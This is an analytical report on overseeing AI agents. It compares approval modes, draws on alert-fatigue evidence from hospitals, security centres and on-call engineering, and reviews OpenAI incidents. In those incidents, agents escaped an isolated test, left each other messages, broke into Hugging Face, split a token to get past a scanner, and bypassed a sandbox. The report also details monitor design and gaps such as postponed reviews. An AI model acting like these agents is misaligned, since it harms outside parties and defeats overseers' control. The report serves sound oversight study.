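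Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The two trends fit that explanation, but some of the added interruptions could be replacing refusals at the approval prompt, since users who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of experience from differences between light and heavy users. A person who signed up in late September and had completed 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

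Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately.

Agents also become harder to watch as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent for that long. A user who interrupts an agent can limit a series of mistakes, but is unlikely to stop it from deleting a branch, which takes seconds.

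*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

Users who correct an agent often may still miss its most serious mistakes. They objected about equally often whether the agent had written nearly all of the code or none of it. But where it had written nearly all the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, and these developers were early adopters, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

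The agent asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic, though, had found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it. An operator shouldn't assume that an agent will ask whenever it is unsure.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The only published comparison of harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use comes from Anthropic. The company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

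Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those were longer and contained more that could trigger a flag, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the real advantage of auto mode would be larger than it appears.

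Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a live database, however carefully users review each action. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if cautious people prefer manual approval and give their agents safer work.

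Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that users were never asked to approve. In manual mode, a broad allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, but auto mode ignores such rules. Anthropic doesn't separate actions that users approved at a prompt from those that a rule let through. If rules let through most of the harmful actions, auto mode could still be safer, but the comparison wouldn't show that people had failed to read their prompts.

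The model's grading adds further uncertainty. A user may knowingly approve a risky command at a prompt without having asked for it in the original request, and the model could count that as unrequested harm. The grading model may also miss some of the same harms as the automated reviewer, so harm in auto mode in particular would be undercounted.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. With 1,000 in each, a gap between 6.3% and 2.4% would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but with 100 in each it easily could. The result is some evidence for auto mode, since it matches the experiment on testers, but it doesn't establish that changing a user's mode would more than halve serious harm.

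### Auto mode as the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). People who had pinned another mode kept it. Enterprise organisations and those using Claude through cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. The October extension to most other Claude apps covers the same three plans, and Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

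The new default makes later usage records hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledged in its study of autonomy that new users approved each action partly because Claude Code started in that mode. Now that new users start in auto mode, a rise in its use is weak evidence that people trust it. Approval rates will increasingly come from people who chose manual approval, and if those people are more careful, the rate could fall below 97% without anyone changing their habits.

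Anthropic also cites productivity in support of the change. At companies that have adopted auto mode, it says, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. But heavy users may be more likely to adopt auto mode, and they might have submitted more pull requests without it. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison of the same people before and after switching, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, but removing prompts would lengthen that time even if the extra work had no value.

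Anthropic could use the staggered change to test for harm more fairly. Many individual users switched in August without choosing to, while Enterprise users stayed on the old default for longer. The company could grade randomly selected sessions from both groups, before and after August 14, to estimate the effect of the new default without relying on flagged sessions or on people's own choice of mode. The October announcement extended the default but included no such results.

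## Records from hospitals, security teams and on-call engineers

Usage records show that people approve nearly everything a coding agent proposes, but they don't show whether those approvals were right. Hospitals have a longer record of a similar decision. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may show an alert, for example because the dose is high or the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by confirming the order anyway. Researchers have counted these overrides for more than twenty years, and some have read patients' charts to judge whether the doctors were right to override.

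### Overrides of drug-safety alerts

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Override rates have stayed high since. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

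The override rate depends on the kind of alert. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a thesis that includes the review, reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 90% of all alerts but only 27% of those about serious overdoses, so they must have been reading at least some of the alerts. At another hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about half to about three-quarters in five years.

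Van der Sijs managed the ordering system at a university hospital in Rotterdam, and began her research after doctors told her that they often dismissed alerts without reading them. But a doctor can also be right to override an alert, and may know that the patient has taken the two flagged drugs together for years, that the allergy record is wrong, or that no other drug would work.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In the studies where experts judged the overrides, the share they found appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

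| Kind of alert | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 27% to 88% |

Experts in the same study mostly agreed with each other, so the wide ranges probably come from differences in the hospitals' alerts and the studies' criteria.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that clinicians overrode about 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, and every accepted alert was right, the clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts, or about a third of those that needed action. The true figures could be lower, because the reviewers looked only at the most frequent overriders.

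Few overrides lead to preventable harm. In three studies that van der Sijs and her co-authors reviewed, harm to the patient followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Not all such harm is preventable, because some drugs harm patients even when they are the best choice available. Two of the studies also measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

Poly and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding a warning was that they would monitor the patient. Monitoring replaces a block with later review, which only works if the review takes place. Van der Sijs and colleagues checked the records of patients whose doctors had overridden a warning that a drug combination could disturb the heart's rhythm. An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can reveal the problem, but only 33% of the patients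 had one within a month. Among those with recordings from before and after the override, 31% showed a clinically relevant change. Doctors ordered more recordings for patients with more risk factors, so those without one may have been at lower risk.

### Repeated reminders

Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. One is overload, in which people receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which any alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using the records of 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

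Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which would mean a fall from 20% to 14%, for example. Each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. These results suggest that reminder overload explains the lower acceptance better than general busyness does.

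The evidence for desensitisation was weaker. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so doctors may well become desensitised to some alerts.

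The study compared clinicians with one another and didn't change how many reminders anyone received. Low acceptance could also cause some of the repeats, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may come back at the next visit. Removing repeats for a random half of clinicians would test whether repeats lower acceptance.

Removing repeats would also remove some reminders that work. After clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, so about one repeat in eight worked after the first reminder had failed. For drug alerts, they overrode 99.9% of repeats, but they accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts in any case.

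### Tiers, hard stops and fewer alerts

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined 71,350 alerts from two hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not.

| Severity of the alert | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
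|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The most severe alerts at the tiered hospital were hard stops, which doctors could not override, so the 100% acceptance rate does not measure attention. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a conference slide about the comparison, suggests that doctors accepted more of them because they had fewer interruptions. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and higher acceptance is only an improvement if the extra changes to orders were right. A hard stop also prevents doctors from making a justified exception.

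Hospitals can also remove irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that did this, and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists didn't necessarily pay more attention. If they had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing their behaviour.

A randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, avoids this problem by measuring which drugs patients received. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by an American association of nurse leaders, reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software gave alerts only for those combinations. The gain is modest, but the trial is the best evidence here that fewer alerts can lead to safer decisions. Most other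 evidence is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, notes that tiered alerts, requiring reasons for overrides, and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each shown promise in single-site studies.

Choosing which alerts to remove is difficult. Van der Sijs and her colleagues showed 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts to 24 doctors and pharmacists and asked which ones the hospital could safely turn off. The respondents did not unanimously agree to remove any of the alerts. A quarter of the respondents would have kept every alert, although doctors' complaints about the number of alerts had prompted the study. Trainees wanted to remove more alerts than specialists did. Some respondents gave reasons for removing alerts that the researchers considered unsafe, such as that they never acted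 on the alert or that only specialists prescribed the drug. Van der Sijs suggests tailoring alerts to a doctor's specialty and experience.

Some alerts fail because the software makes the right response awkward. Iron reduces the absorption of certain antibiotics, so patients should take them hours apart. In the Rotterdam system, doctors had to scroll down to see the advice on timing, and they had no button for adjusting the order. In about 17% of these alerts, the doctor had already set the correct interval.

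On eight wards, the researchers taught staff about these combinations, gave them a table of the correct intervals and followed up individual mistakes. The share of combinations given too close together fell from 56% to 36%, and was 39% two years later. Nurses made many of the corrections themselves, and the table was still on the wall of many medication rooms. A later attempt across 28 wards had almost no effect (47% before, 45% after). The new wards did not have the table, and staff got less direct feedback. Because the two attempts differed in several ways, the table may not explain the whole difference in results.

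Timing matters for other alerts too. A doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing alerts that appeared when a patient's record opened, because the doctor had opened it for another purpose. Some participants felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. So an operator who only asks reviewers whether they feel tired could mistake indifference for a healthy workload.

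### What security analysts call a false positive

Analysts in a security operations centre review alarms about possible break-ins to an organisation's computers. As Axelsson predicted, most of these alarms aren't caused by an attack. But in *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts about the alarms they called false, and most were benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan.

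The earlier figure of 49% for benign triggers comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 115 million alerts from one centre over four years.

A detector that recognises scans more accurately will still flag the administrator's scan. To remove that alarm, the software needs a record of who has permission to scan, much as an agent monitor needs information about whose branches the user meant. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms analysts can interpret and act on quickly would reduce burnout and improve decisions.

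Security analysts can often tell whether an alarm is a real problem without being able to explain how they know. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification.

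The 83% is imprecise because so few people were tested, and like any accuracy figure, it means little without the share of alarms that were real. The weak justifications are a problem for any system that requires reviewers to give a reason. Having to write a reason may make people pause, but how plausible the reason sounds doesn't prove whether the decision was right.

### Limits on pages for on-call engineers

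An on-call engineer carries a pager, or now usually a phone, and must respond when a service fails. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends that every page require action and some thought from the engineer, because people who get too many pages start to second-guess, skim or ignore them, even when the problem is real. If a fixed routine would solve the problem, a program should run it.

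Google also limits incidents to two per 12-hour shift. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing the bug and writing a report. Google wants the typical shift to have none, because a team that already gets pages every day will exceed the limit when something else breaks.

The target has to be far below the limit because the number of incidents varies from shift to shift. If incidents arrive independently at an average of two per shift, about 32% of shifts will have more than two. For at least half of shifts to have none, the average can be no higher than about 0.69, and then no more than about 3% of shifts will have more than two.

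Google expects a team that exceeds the limit for a long period, such as a quarter, to take corrective measures. Google's *On-Call* adds that engineers should spend at least half their time on project work, so they can fix the causes of recurring problems. Only one engineer takes the pages during a shift. O'Reilly's *Dealing with Interrupts*, a chapter about Google's practice, explains that this spares the rest of the team and avoids the bystander effect, in which each person assumes somebody else will respond.

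Google bases these rules on experience and arithmetic, so they are weaker evidence than the hospital trial. Their main advantage is that they set the limit by the time people need to deal with a problem properly, rather than by the number of alerts the software produces.

### Artificial threats in airport screening

Airport screeners look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images, but real threats are so rare that a screener's record can't show how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and then learns that it was artificial. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 text noting that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals for radar operators and factory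 inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how the practice is used to measure how well screeners detect threats. It is also used to make threats appear more often and to give screeners regular feedback, both of which improved detection in laboratory searches for rare targets.

CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on security screening, describes a study that used artificial threats to track screeners' performance on the job. When the workload was high, their hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. The early drop is small compared with the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%. Training, regular breaks or the artificial threats themselves may have kept the screeners alert. The study can't separate these effects because it measured only screeners who were already seeing artificial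 threats.

A screener's score also depends on which threats the software inserts. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over time and using a large, representative set of items. It also recommends accounting for each item's difficulty and viewing angle, and for how cluttered the bag is. Estimating a hit rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 artificial threats. A reviewer who saw two a day would need about six working weeks to see that many.

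The images also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, which could undermine the method. If screeners learn to recognise the flaws, their scores may be a poor measure of their ability to find a real bomb.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

Override rates in hospitals don't predict approval rates for agents. Doctors who get a drug alert are reviewing their own decision, while users who get a permission prompt are reviewing the agent's. Users have less reason to defend the agent's decision than doctors have to defend their own, but they may also understand it less well.

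Operators can, however, copy the practice of having experts judge a sample of decisions. With 496 overrides, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* could estimate the share that were appropriate to within about 4 percentage points. The same number of routine permission prompts might contain no harmful actions, so experts should focus on approvals of actions that a monitor had flagged.

Planting artificial threats should also work well in the monitoring of AI agents, and Anthropic's experiment on testers already used the method. The planted command has to fit the session, because a command to delete a database would look artificial in a project that has no database. The system must also keep the command from running if the reviewer approves it.

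Google's method of setting a limit is more useful to agent operators than the limit itself. If a reviewer has six hours a day for flags and each takes five minutes, the limit is 72 flags a day. If the reviewer also spends an average of ten minutes per flag correcting the rule or permission that caused it, the limit falls to 24, but the corrections should reduce later false alarms.

Keeping to such a limit is harder with agents. Doctors mostly handle the alerts from their own orders, so the speed at which they write orders caps the number of alerts each one sees. But one user can start dozens of agents that work through the night and produce new flags faster than anyone can correct the causes.

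A doctor who meets a hard stop can choose another drug or call a pharmacist, but an agent can send several variations of a refused command within a minute. If each one goes to a person, the reviewer gets a series of near-identical prompts, and Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that people respond less to repeated alerts. It would be better to combine the attempts into one escalation that also shows the earlier refusals.

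Suppressing repeat alerts is riskier with agents than with prescriptions. A repeat alert about the same two drugs for the same patient usually concerns the same decision, but a second command to delete a branch may name a different branch. The software should therefore treat a command as a repeat only if both the action and its target are the same.

Many agents share a model and tools, so one change can set off the same alarm for all of them. Suppose a reviewer can clear 12 flags an hour and receives 6 on average. If the flags arrive independently, more than 12 will arrive in only about 1% of hours. If they arrive in bursts of 20, with the same average, a burst will begin in about 26% of hours. Grouping a burst into one case would save most of the work, but a single verdict could approve a harmful action hidden among 19 harmless ones. The software should apply the verdict only to actions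 with the same effect on the same kind of target, and show the reviewer the others separately.

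## Incident reports on alerts and the responses to them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had to decide several times whether to stop a test because of an alert about the company's AI agents. Most of these agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work without internet access, but some got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

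The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team notices agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
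| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of an internal service | Staff discover that agents have administrator access, take the service offline and make repairs |
| July 7 | None described | Security tests resume |
| July 11 to 13 | None described, while agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| July 19 | The security tool raises an alert about unusual requests on OpenAI's network | Staff start stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
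| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

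Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how staff handled the alerts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and 13, but did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies.

### What went wrong at each alert

The alerts of June 27 and July 5 were both correct. The first came two weeks before the break-in and the second six days before. Detection failed later, between July 8 and 13, when agents were back on the internet and then inside Hugging Face's systems. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, weren't running on these tests.

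Even the alert of July 19 didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face. It concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that the agents were responsible. But Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have made the connection anyway.

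On June 27 the alert worked, and the mistake was in judging how serious the activity was. Staff already knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. Scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a security test, much as an administrator's scan looks normal to a security analyst. OpenAI also doesn't say how many other alerts the staff were handling, so there's no basis for blaming alert fatigue.

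Some staff also had information that didn't reach others. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and responders saw them again in June. But OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and didn't realize how significant the agents' communication was. They had the damaged service repaired, and tests resumed on July 7. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. If it had been clear who was responsible for the problem, somebody might have asked, before the tests restarted, why the agents were cooperating.

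It's harder to tell whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the test. The on-call staff advised against stopping it, but OpenAI doesn't say who had the final decision. It plans to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear.

Slowness mattered on July 19, though it can't explain the June decision, which staff had two weeks to reverse. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from a service that OpenAI uses to store them. Stopping the tests within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented this.

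An earlier stop might not have prevented the break-in. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than OpenAI, which wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The repairs in July didn't keep the agents off the internet, and the same repairs in June might also have failed. Acting in May could have made more difference, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was in training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

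### The 30-minute rules

After the incident, OpenAI extended its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, and connected them to a system that notifies staff. It aims to send a notice within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

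The last rule shifts the burden of proof. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, an activity with a severe alert continues only if staff can show that nothing is wrong. Suppose that after 30 minutes they think there's a 10% chance that the flag is correct. They would probably let the test run if they needed evidence of harm to stop it, but under the new rule they must pause it.

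The word "conclusively" therefore sets a threshold, although OpenAI doesn't give it a number. If it means being at least 99% sure the flag is false, staff should pause whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. By the earlier cost-based rule, that is worthwhile if letting a harmful activity continue would cost at least 99 times as much as an unnecessary pause. If a pause costs $10,000, the harm would have to cost about $1 million. An intrusion into another company could easily cost that much, but filling a test machine's disk wouldn't.

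The rule becomes expensive if most pages are false. Suppose staff get 50 pages a week, of which one is correct, and can dismiss 80% of the false ones before they cause a pause. The rest cause about ten unnecessary pauses, which at $10,000 each cost about $98,000 a week. To justify the rule, the one correct page has to prevent at least that much harm. Several teams also have to answer every page, some of them at night. If the pauses become a nuisance, staff may start dismissing flags on weaker evidence, and the burden of proof would shift back without anyone changing the rule.

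OpenAI is also developing severity levels that define in advance which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond. This could prevent a repeat of the June decision, because on-call staff would no longer have to judge for themselves how serious an unfamiliar behaviour is. But the levels only cover behaviour that someone has foreseen, and few people would have predicted that agents would leave each other notes in a software store.

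### What OpenAI changed in October and November

OpenAI described the expanded system on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). False alarms had already limited round-the-clock paging. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training the most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other activity page staff during office hours, and paging is off for OpenAI's internal use of Codex.

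All three alerts in the Hugging Face incident came on a weekend. If tests such as ExploitGym fall under the office-hours rule, a similar alert would wait until Monday. Eight-hour days from Monday to Friday cover only 24% of the week, but agents can run at any hour.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI reviews activity in several layers to reduce the false alarms that reach people. The first layer uses activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms. A language model then reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines the cases that remain suspicious. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the agent's record with network logs, then determines whether to alert a person.

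OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to the next layer, a language model. This can reveal harm that the probes missed much more cheaply than human review, but not harm that the language model also fails to recognise. Activity from the training of the most advanced models and from internal Codex use skips the probes and goes straight to the language model.

These reviews happen at intervals, which adds to the delay before anyone can respond. In training and internal Codex use, a review happens when an agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart. If an agent did something harmful just after a review, up to 30 minutes could pass before the next one, another 30 before staff got a notice, and 30 more before the expected pause. This 90-minute total is a worst case, and Diario TI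 reports that the highest-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes.

An older version of the monitor, used until July 21, could take much longer. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it in what they called a pilot and didn't assess the later changes. According to Diario TI, this version reviewed an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. About 10% of the Codex activity that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems and is still working on one.

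A late or missing answer to a page can also delay a stop. In August OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if staff didn't respond, and in October it was still developing a safeguard to pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until such a safeguard works, the expected pause depends on someone answering the page.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces a response. Once somebody stops a task, Control Room refuses permission. The model can take up to 35 seconds to stop because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. When OpenAI trains its most advanced models, a monitor can also order the stop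 itself.

With Control Room, carrying out a stop takes much less time than deciding on one. Control Room also blocks every request if it breaks down, so an agent can't escape control by disabling it. This blocking policy already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The drawback is that a fault in one system can halt all of this work, including tasks nobody has flagged.

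### Testing the new monitors on the old incident

In its August report, OpenAI said its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It later gave more detail from a simulation that replayed the agents' recorded behaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the simulation, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

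These two intervals are hard to reconcile with the August timeline, in which agents reached the public internet just after midnight on July 8, about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. The simulation may start from a later escape, on July 9. Agents had already run commands on a system outside OpenAI by the time of an alert 30 hours before the break-in. That would weaken OpenAI's claim that staff could have stepped in well before its models reached external services.

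OpenAI ran the simulation itself, after studying the incident in detail and using what it learned to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, which makes the test easier. Nobody has published an independent check. The published results also don't include how many false pages the same monitors would have produced in those weeks, which matters because a monitor that paged staff every hour would also have given more than a day's warning.

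The simulation can show that a page would have arrived, but the page would have prevented the break-in only if staff had followed the new rule. Staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

An incident in September is better evidence, because OpenAI didn't know the answer beforehand. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its safeguards. The response was much faster than in July, but this is only one case, and any incident that the monitors missed would be absent from the record.

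OpenAI also reports that Auto-review, which it hadn't used in the ExploitGym tests, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent record it examined. This result is also retrospective and comes from what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments.

### Pausing a session for its user

On July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in, OpenAI published an account of problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the one that split an authentication token in two to get past a scanner. According to OpenAI, the model was trying to use the token to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but OpenAI would not have approved the attempt as a whole.

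In another case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox, then posted them to a public GitHub project instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to a public contest.

OpenAI withdrew internal access to the model and built the trajectory monitor, which can pause a session for its user to review. The monitor pauses the session before anyone investigates, so the agent can do no more harm while the user thinks. A false alarm usually delays only one session, though the delay could last all night if the user is asleep.

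To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that all the ones they missed were low severity. The model didn't always repeat the misbehaviour, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. OpenAI gave no counts, and it had designed the safeguards in response to the same kind of incident.

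The severity ratings should also be read with caution. One missed action was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before running. A low severity rating fits that outcome, but the same miss could be serious next time.

The test doesn't measure how often the monitor pauses harmless sessions, because every replayed situation had involved misbehaviour. OpenAI described the first version as deliberately conservative and later adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. Without knowing how many sessions ran in that time, we can't put a useful upper limit on the rate of harm.

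In the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate tests shared credentials and methods through the message board, so one agent could find a credential and another could use it. Reading one session's trajectory might not have been enough to detect this, because a monitor would have to compare several sessions to see the whole sequence.

OpenAI also offers monitoring to customers who build their own agents, but a false alarm can do them more harm. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation, which customers generally can't resume. Stopping it doesn't undo completed actions. OpenAI warns that a flag isn't proof of wrongdoing and recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. Diario TI adds that OpenAI doesn't routinely send these cases to its own reviewers, so customers need their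 own staff to investigate alerts.

### When nobody notices for months

A deadline that starts with an alert gives no protection while the harm remains undetected. In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June and was discovered in August, and the government learned of it in September. Based on the months alone, the access went undetected for between 32 and 91 days.

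A response within 30 minutes of the discovery would have shortened that period by very little. A pause in August can only prevent further access. The delay in telling the government was a separate failure because it postponed any protective steps that depended on the government knowing. An operator should therefore measure the time from the action to its discovery, the time from discovery to notifying those affected, and how quickly staff answer a page.

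### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

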